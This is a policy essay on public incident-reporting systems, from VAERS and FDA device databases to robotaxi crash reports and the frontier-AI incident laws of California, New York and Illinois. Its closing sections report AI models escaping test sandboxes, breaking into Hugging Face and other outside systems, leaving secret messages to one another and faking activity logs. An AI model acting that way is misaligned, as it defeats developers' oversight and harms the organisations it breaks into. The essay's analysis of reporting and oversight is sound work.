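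This arithmetic does not prove that the vaccines were safe. Many deaths after vaccination are never reported to VAERS, so a low count could hide a real increase. The expected number of deaths is also uncertain, because the first people vaccinated were older than average, which raises it, while people close to death may not have been vaccinated, which lowers it.

To learn whether a vaccine causes deaths, researchers need to compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people. VAERS usually cannot provide the number of people vaccinated, though Covid-19 was an exception because the CDC had reliable counts of doses (CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*). The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* explains that officials can follow up worrying reports with other systems, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink. This network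 uses medical records from several health care organisations, so researchers can count both the people vaccinated and the illnesses that nobody reported to VAERS.

### Signals that proved real

A few reports can be strong evidence of harm if the illness is otherwise very rare. Three weeks before Carlson's broadcast, federal agencies had recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six women, out of nearly seven million people vaccinated, developed blood clots in the brain together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. Six deaths from heart disease among that many people would not have suggested a link to the vaccine, but this combination was so unusual that chance was an unlikely explanation. Later investigation confirmed the link.

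An earlier case involved a more common illness, a bowel obstruction called intussusception. In July 1999 the CDC described 15 infants who had developed it after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. All 15 cases came from VAERS. The CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that autumn. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, physician Jake Scott uses the case to compare VAERS to a smoke detector.

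Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and roughly 50 in every 100,000 infants have intussusception in a year, so about 14 cases would be expected by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had 12. But VAERS usually receives only a fraction of cases, so 12 reports implied that many more infants had fallen ill. Early studies in California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, and later research estimated about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

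### Device reports that the public could not see

Outsiders can find such patterns only if the reports reach the public database. In 2000 the FDA began letting makers of certain devices bypass MAUDE. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped devise the arrangement, said that about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Under "alternative summary reporting", exempted companies sent the agency a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year. Reviewers could then look for new problems or sudden increases in known ones.

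The FDA at first published the list of exempt devices, but later stopped. The programme grew to cover about 100 types of device, and few people outside the agency knew about it. Even Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of it, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

That investigation, published in March 2019, found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. The public figures for surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, were especially misleading. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and the hidden database received nearly 10,000, so anyone who searched MAUDE saw less than 1 percent of the reports.

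Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked up. He later searched the FDA's public database of device failures for similar cases and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that keeping reports out of public view also helped sales staff, who could show doctors only the short public list of problems.

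The FDA said the programme handled well-understood problems efficiently so that staff could concentrate on new ones. Kessler's account of the workload makes this plausible. But a surgeon choosing a stapler needs to know how often it fails, even if officials already know about the failure. The agency had held the reports for years when the investigation appeared. It began reviewing stapler safety soon afterwards, and later reclassified staplers so that it could regulate them more strictly. This timing suggests that outside attention prompted it to act.

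In June 2019 the FDA released 5.7 million of the hidden reports and ended the programme. People injured by devices began citing the reports in lawsuits, KFF Health News reported. The programme was supposed to exclude all deaths except some involving older heart valves, but the files included 176 deaths, 59 of which did not qualify for the exception.

Other exemptions also hid harm. A maker of pelvic mesh could file what looked like one injury in MAUDE and attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. The public could get the spreadsheet only by request. Edwards Lifesciences used summaries to report more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve, which it said avoided duplicate reports. Few doctors would have found this total, though it does not show how many deaths the valve caused, because many of the patients had serious heart disease.

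The FDA kept a separate summary programme for less serious malfunctions. Its reports appear in MAUDE and cannot include deaths or serious injuries, according to Medical Device Network. In 2019 about 5,600 types of device, or 87 percent of the total, were eligible. Counting entries can still badly understate the number of malfunctions, because a single summary may represent 156 of them.

The FDA also continued summary reporting of more serious harm through exemptions that it never made public, according to a study in the medical journal The BMJ described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). In 57 percent of the summary reports, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11 percent wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

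### New rules and a new platform

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace its separate databases (RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*). It replaced FAERS and displays data from VAERS, which the FDA still runs jointly with the CDC. The agency planned to move MAUDE's device reports to it by the end of May. According to the FDA, the old systems handled about six million reports a year and cost about $37 million to run. The new platform publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months.

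Faster publication could help outsiders notice a cluster of injuries sooner, but it does not show how many devices are in use or make a vague report clearer. In device data that the FDA updated in September 2026, the most common problem was an implant's failure to bond with bone, which had 174,308 entries. This category includes dental implants, which dentists fit in very large numbers. Another 9,297 entries were labeled "No Apparent Adverse Event".

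VAERS also changed in May 2025, when its public files began to include follow-up reports about the same patient, vaccine and dose. Previously they had only the first report. Researchers can now see how a case developed or whether a later report corrected an earlier one, but anyone who counts each row as a separate case will count some cases more than once.

In October 2026 the federal health department announced a larger push on vaccine injuries. It proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries to VAERS and said electronic health records would have to include health problems linked to vaccines. It also opened a clinic for people who report such problems. Aboulenein (2026, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*) notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office.

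Busy doctors may well skip filling in a VAERS form between appointments, so payment could bring in cases that the system now misses. Scott objects that reports gathered through the payments and the clinic would record people's beliefs about what caused an illness without anyone checking them. The number of recorded injuries would rise even if vaccines harmed no more people than before. Officials could still search the extra reports for unusual illnesses, but comparing totals from before and after the payments would not show whether vaccines had become more harmful.

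### How confidential reporting works

Mistakes by hospital staff are harder for outsiders to report than a broken device or an illness after a vaccine. A patient may never learn that a nurse nearly gave her the wrong drug. If the nurse doesn't report the mistake, the hospital won't know to fix the labels that confused him.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tries to make it safer for hospital staff to report errors. A hospital can collect reports of errors and near misses and send them to a patient safety organisation, a federally certified body that studies them. The reports and the resulting analysis are then privileged. A patient who sues the hospital generally cannot obtain them, a regulator usually cannot demand them, and the hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. The organisations can pool reports from many hospitals, which helps them find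 patterns in errors that are rare at any one hospital.

The Act does not protect the patient's medical record or other documents that the hospital keeps for separate purposes. An injured patient can still use these in court, but may not learn what the hospital concluded about the cause. Hospitals and patients have fought over which documents the Act protects, especially reports that state law already required.

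### Whether secrecy brings more reports

The case for keeping reports confidential rests on the reasonable assumption that people are less willing to report harm they may be blamed for. Nursing homes, for example, were much less likely to report serious falls in their care than falls that had happened before a resident moved in.

But confidentiality has not given hospitals a nearly complete record of harm. In July 2025 the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Its reviewers had already identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and they checked whether the hospitals' incident reporting or other surveillance systems had recorded them. The hospitals had missed 49 percent, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review.

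Staff often said they had not considered an event to be harm, or that their hospital did not normally record such events. Promising confidentiality would solve neither problem. Fear may still have played a part, since staff who had kept quiet to avoid blame would be unlikely to admit it to a federal inspector. But hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

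In 2012, the inspector general had found that hospitals missed a much higher share of events, 86 percent. Confidential reporting under the 2005 Act expanded between the two studies, but it probably does not explain the improvement. The 2012 study covered only incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted other ways of finding harm. In the later study, hospitals caught most of the events they found by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, which can reveal harm even when no nurse or doctor files a report.

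Hospitals also did not always learn from the events they recorded. Of 48 recorded events for which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17, and fewer still led to improvements. A public database at least lets other people pursue a report that its recipient ignores, as happened in the stapler investigation.

None of this shows that the number of reports would stay the same if hospitals had to publish them. The inspector general did not compare protected reports with unprotected ones. Legal duties to report to outsiders have not worked well either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that few of the events hospitals captured reached the agency that runs Medicare or state governments. The evidence supports protecting the person who reports, but it is much weaker for keeping everything about the event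 secret.

Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly. Removing identifying details works less well in a small hospital, where colleagues may still recognise an unusual case. It also means that patients cannot learn from the reports which hospital had the problem.

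### Minnesota's short list

A 2003 law made Minnesota the first state to publish how often each hospital had events from a national list of serious errors. The list now has 29 kinds of event, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, an object left inside a patient, or a fall that causes death or serious injury. Hospitals must report each event to the state and send an analysis of the causes and a plan to prevent a repeat. The state publishes the hospital's name, the type of event and how badly it hurt patients, but keeps the full analysis confidential.

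A short list makes reporting easier and leaves less room for argument about what counts. Operating on the wrong knee is an error regardless of how sick the patient was, so it needs no risk adjustment. Falls and pressure ulcers are less clear-cut, because frail patients are more likely to have them even with good care. The state therefore publishes the number of surgical procedures and days of patient care at each hospital, so that readers can estimate rough rates.

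The counts are still difficult to interpret. A hospital with no reported events may be safe, small or poor at noticing mistakes, and most hospitals have too few events for a yearly change to be informative. The statewide total more than doubled in 2008, after Minnesota widened its definitions to include falls that caused serious disability and more kinds of pressure ulcer. That increase was not evidence that hospitals had become more dangerous. The state's figures also lack a comparison group, so they can't show whether publication made hospitals safer.

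## Public records of AI incidents that already exist

Most of what the public can read about harm from AI comes from news stories. The United States has no general public register of AI incidents like the FDA's registers for drugs and devices, so volunteers and international officials have compiled collections from press reports. But American regulators already require companies to report harm from automated cars and medical devices, and the regulators publish much of what they receive.

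### Collections built from news reports

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. Anyone can submit a news report. Editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident, and by the end of July 2026 the numbers had reached 1618. The editors depend on what journalists and courts have published, so many incident titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

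The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has automated the same job. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (it plausibly could have) and everything else. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, for example, the event becomes a hazard. Finally, a model compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor to determine whether to merge it with one of them.

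The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events. A death in May and the family's lawsuit in August could therefore count as two incidents. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

In September 2026 the OECD's monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly 11 times the number of incidents listed in the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap exists because the two count different things. For example, the headline of one of the monitor's entries that month was a warning from China's spy chief about AI-driven threats to national security.

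The OECD has also written a common reporting framework, so that different bodies record the same facts about an incident, such as the country, the industry and who was affected. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly in this format. According to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the framework prompted two international standards bodies to start work on incident standards.

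### Why the yearly total rises

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database recorded fewer than 100 a year before 2022. TIME presented the rise as evidence of growing harm and quoted Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors: "AI is already causing real world harm". TIME also said that the rise partly reflected more media coverage.

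Atherton's statement is true, and 362 incidents are enough to support it. But the total isn't adjusted for how much people used AI. If they used it twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of incidents per use fell by about 22 percent, even though more people were hurt. Journalists also seem to be writing more about AI of every kind, since the OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure risk either, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it.

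The total also depends on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November and January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Faked videos around its election had led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Other incidents in the batch were years old, including an alleged wrongful arrest from 2021 based on facial recognition. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years keep changing because of such late additions.

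The press had already published each story, so the database mainly helps outsiders compare them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, found that the share involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share it attributed to AI systems not working well enough fell. Nobody could have seen this from scattered articles. These trends may still reflect which incidents reporters can find as much as which ones occur. A reporter can easily find a fake advertisement with a celebrity's face, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by software may never know it happened.

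Neither collection can include an incident that stayed inside a company. McGregor hoped companies would contribute their own records, but eight years later they mostly have not. He blames product liability law, since a frank written account of how a product hurt someone would help an injured person's lawyer. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where they have long experience collecting reports and companies have less to fear from lawsuits.

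### Crashes that companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report crashes involving two kinds of software. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving, at least in some places. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

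Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash is reportable only if the driving system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company must report the crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and companies report less serious crashes monthly, mostly those with more than $1,000 of damage. The 30-second rule stops a company from leaving out crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment, but it also means that a report does not show that the software caused the crash.

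NHTSA publishes the entries as companies submit them, and companies must report a crash even if they have not verified it. The agency can investigate further and seek penalties of up to $139 million for a related series of late, incomplete or false reports.

The current rules, which took effect in June 2025, give companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes, because NHTSA's own staff often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes involving automated vehicles and of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed, and it no longer requires several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates the reporting burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, though some of the reduction comes from better estimates. Comparisons of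 crash totals from before and after June 2025 have to account for the narrower rules.

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, while others may hear of it only if the owner complains. Suppose two carmakers' driver-assistance systems are each involved in 100 serious crashes. One carmaker learns of 95 from its cars' data, and the other learns of 20 from customers. The first carmaker's system will look almost five times as dangerous because the company has better information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this problem and says that the reports do not represent all crashes.

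### Adding the miles

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the company had entered "none" for the driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, accounted for 455 of them, partly because Cruise, a rival, described its driverless cars as having a remote operator. With those cars included, Waymo still accounted for 79 percent of 576 crashes. A reader with only these counts would conclude that Waymo was by far the most dangerous operator.

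Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with the rate for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

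Waymo has since published results for about 271 million miles, up to June 2026. Its percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Occurred | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 0.18 |

Seventy-eight crashes violent enough to set off an airbag sound alarming until one knows that human drivers would probably have had more than 400.

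Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders have found an improvement too. Jang cites a 2026 study for an insurers' research institute, in which Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. However, Waymo drives only on city roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not hold elsewhere. Its cars are also often empty. Jang found no passenger in 52 percent of driverless crashes, and estimated that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often someone was hurt in automated and human crashes.

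Most other operators do not publish their mileage, so Jang used the federal reports to compare the kinds of crash that automated cars and human drivers have, which does not require mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This could mean that automated cars are good at stopping in time. It could also be partly because they brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, though Jang found no sign of that. Without the reports, nobody outside the companies could have made this comparison across operators.

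### What the redactions hid

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to operate, and the written account of what happened. Tesla files about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports and has redacted the written account in 99.9 percent of them, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla argues that disclosure would cause it financial harm.

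Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles and openly criticizes Tesla's redactions, tried to identify the crashes anyway. Tesla's reports still give the city, month, model, time and often the speed. Journalists compared these details with local news stories and checked that only one fatal crash fitted, much as Sweeney had matched hospital records to newspaper reports. By October 2026 they had identified nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. When a motorcyclist died in Moraine, Ohio, every news outlet described the other vehicle only as a sedan, but Tesla's report showed that it was a Tesla with driver assistance on. Electrek also noticed that a fatal crash in New Jersey was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next release. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026)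 reported further matches in November.

These matches show that the software was on shortly before people died, which families and local police may not have known. Tesla withholds the details that would help determine whether the software was at fault, so the matches cannot settle that question.

Redaction can also make a company look worse than it is. For most of a year Tesla hid the accounts of its robotaxi crashes as well, and the public counted them all as crashes by an automated system. Tesla released all 17 accounts in the spring of 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* shows that in six of the crashes the Tesla was standing still when something hit it. But in two others a remote human operator had taken over from the software and driven the car into a fence or a barricade.

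Even a full account is the company's own version of the crash. Jang used a language model to identify, from these accounts, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded elsewhere on the form indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven.

### AI in the medical device database

MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, includes reports on devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The researchers caution that these products may simply have had more users or more conscientious manufacturers.

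None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32 percent gave no date, compared with 22 percent for medical devices in general. The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the data were of people who used the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device was not responsible. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, yet both described a failure to send emergency alerts, which could kill someone if it happened again.

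Filling in the forms better would not solve the main problem Babic and colleagues identify, which is that some AI errors can be detected only by comparing many predictions with what happened. Suppose a device estimates an 80 percent chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, and only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, because about 80 of them should have had it. But a doctor who sees one of the healthy patients has no error to report, since an 80 percent estimate allows for a 20 percent chance that the patient is healthy.

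The same is true of a device that works well on average but fails more often for one ethnic group, or one that gets worse after a hospital starts using it on patients unlike those in its training data. Doctors may also ignore a tool that doesn't help them, and no one reports it. Babic and his co-authors suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about any significant change in a device's training data or in how hospitals use it. Officials would then know where to look, but they would still need results from large groups of patients to tell whether the device had become less accurate.

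Researchers have still learned from the database by combining it with other records. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices, including 43 that manufacturers had recalled, and added safety notices from 18 European countries.

| Where the device had a reported problem | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
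| Neither source | 826 | 2.7% |
| FDA database only | 36 | 16.7% |
| European notices only | 25 | 28.0% |
| Both | 16 | 50.0% |

The numbers in the lower rows are small, and some of the reports may have come after a recall rather than before it. Still, 25 of the devices had problems that an American hospital searching only the FDA's database would have missed. Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices with no study of their performance in clinical use, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. Other differences between the devices may partly explain the gap, but a hospital can check for such a study before it buys a device, when there may be no incident reports yet.

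## Serious incidents reported by frontier AI developers

American regulators publish much of what carmakers tell them about crashes. Since January 2026, California has required frontier AI developers to report certain incidents, but those reports are confidential. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### What the state laws require

California's law, SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

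The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

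A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

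According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer's report must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES must review each developer's report and may pass it to legislators, the governor or federal officials. Members of the public can also report incidents.

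The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one by request. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information". The yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and catastrophic harm as California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

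Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The Illinois deadlines below come from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, and the starting date comes from WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website.

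| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury may be imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | – |
| First yearly audits | – | – | January 2028 |

Illinois will require frontier AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of each audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California legislators dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

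New York also keeps individual reports from the public, but its officials have more discretion over what else the public sees. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026) allows, but does not require, the state's new AI office to consider further publication rules, including rules on publishing information after a critical safety incident.

Fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

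### Europe and Congress

The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites Article 73, which will require companies to report such incidents to national regulators. That article covers AI systems used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not require officials to publish the reports.

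The United States has no equivalent federal law. Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it, unless the event also involves something like a data breach or harm to consumers. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three larger proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and Congress had not passed any of them by 4 December.

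A federal reporting law could still change what the states receive. California and New York both let their officials accept an equivalent federal duty in place of the state one. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's SB 53 does not require one, so California could end up receiving less information than it does now.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

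Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July. It had detected and stopped the attack by itself, and it reported more than 17,000 automated actions. At that point OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its testing. Days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It also disclosed that it had switched off safety filters to measure the models' full hacking ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

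At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The state's conclusion is easy to accept for three of the four kinds of incident. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one way a catastrophe could happen, but there were no reports that this attack had hurt anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

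The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out because it does not require anyone to be hurt. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so its evaluation falls outside the exclusion, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes that sort of evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to evade its monitoring.

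OpenAI could reply that this deception did not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 does not define. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs. Even if the state was right, a law that lets a company decide whether its own model's deception was serious enough to report will miss cases that officials would want to see.

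Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed that bill but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

### What the investigators left out

Because no law required a full account, the public relied on what OpenAI published and on outside investigators it invited. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' activity from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May.

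According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the models did, but it provides little evidence about whether the company behaved responsibly. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, praised the investigators' work but pointed out that it barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures.

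METR may have had to accept narrow terms to get any access, and a limited outside report is better than none. But investigators who need a company's permission have a reason not to upset it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect organisations that evaluate models from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation of the incident, and he can demand documents that METR did not have.

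Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed four cases, between 30 July and 9 September 2026, in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulations, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It called their behaviour misaligned, but found no attempt to conceal it.

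SB 53 did not cover these cases either, according to Mission Local. If Anthropic was right about concealment, its models had not deceived it, which put these cases further from the legal threshold than OpenAI's. Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily publishing an unflattering judgement. But it was assessing its own models, and its finding does not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported.

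Voluntary disclosure can also make companies that report nothing look safer than they are. In July, KQED found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its test environment. Meta later disclosed an incident, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not made public. According to CalMatters (2025), only three of the 13 companies that a Stanford University group studied in 2025 regularly reported incidents.

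### How much to publish

A company may describe an incident less frankly if it expects the public to read its report. Hospital staff's safety reports are protected for the same reason. But a nurse chooses whether to report and may lose her job for it, whereas SB 53 requires a company to report. Employees who raise concerns have a stronger claim to protection than the company does. There is still good reason to keep some of the detail confidential, because a developer worried about publicity can meet its legal duty with a few vague sentences.

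Incident reports may also contain trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its models or arranges its computers. Regulators can remove these details and publish the rest. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A company may claim that too much of a report is secret, as Tesla's critics say it does with its crash reports, so officials need to check the redactions against the original.

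The danger of helping attackers is more serious. An exact account of how a model broke into a computer system could let others repeat the attack before anyone has fixed the flaw. Officials could delay publication until a fix is ready and describe the method only in general terms, as news coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion mostly did. Delay would not work for an incident in which a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, because there would be no fix to wait for. Those details should stay with a few officials indefinitely.

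Companies also fear that frank reports will help people sue them. A legislature could keep the reports out of court but still allow companies' ordinary records to be used there, as Congress did for hospitals' safety reports. Companies could then report candidly and still be held liable for harm they caused. Complete secrecy would shield them more, because people who don't know that an AI system harmed them can't sue.

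Publication lets outsiders check a company's account of an incident. A short notice gives them little to check, but few people could make sense of thousands of pages of logs. Publication helps most when a notice makes definite claims that someone else can contradict. If OpenAI had said in July that only a handful of actions reached Hugging Face, Hugging Face's own records would have shown otherwise.

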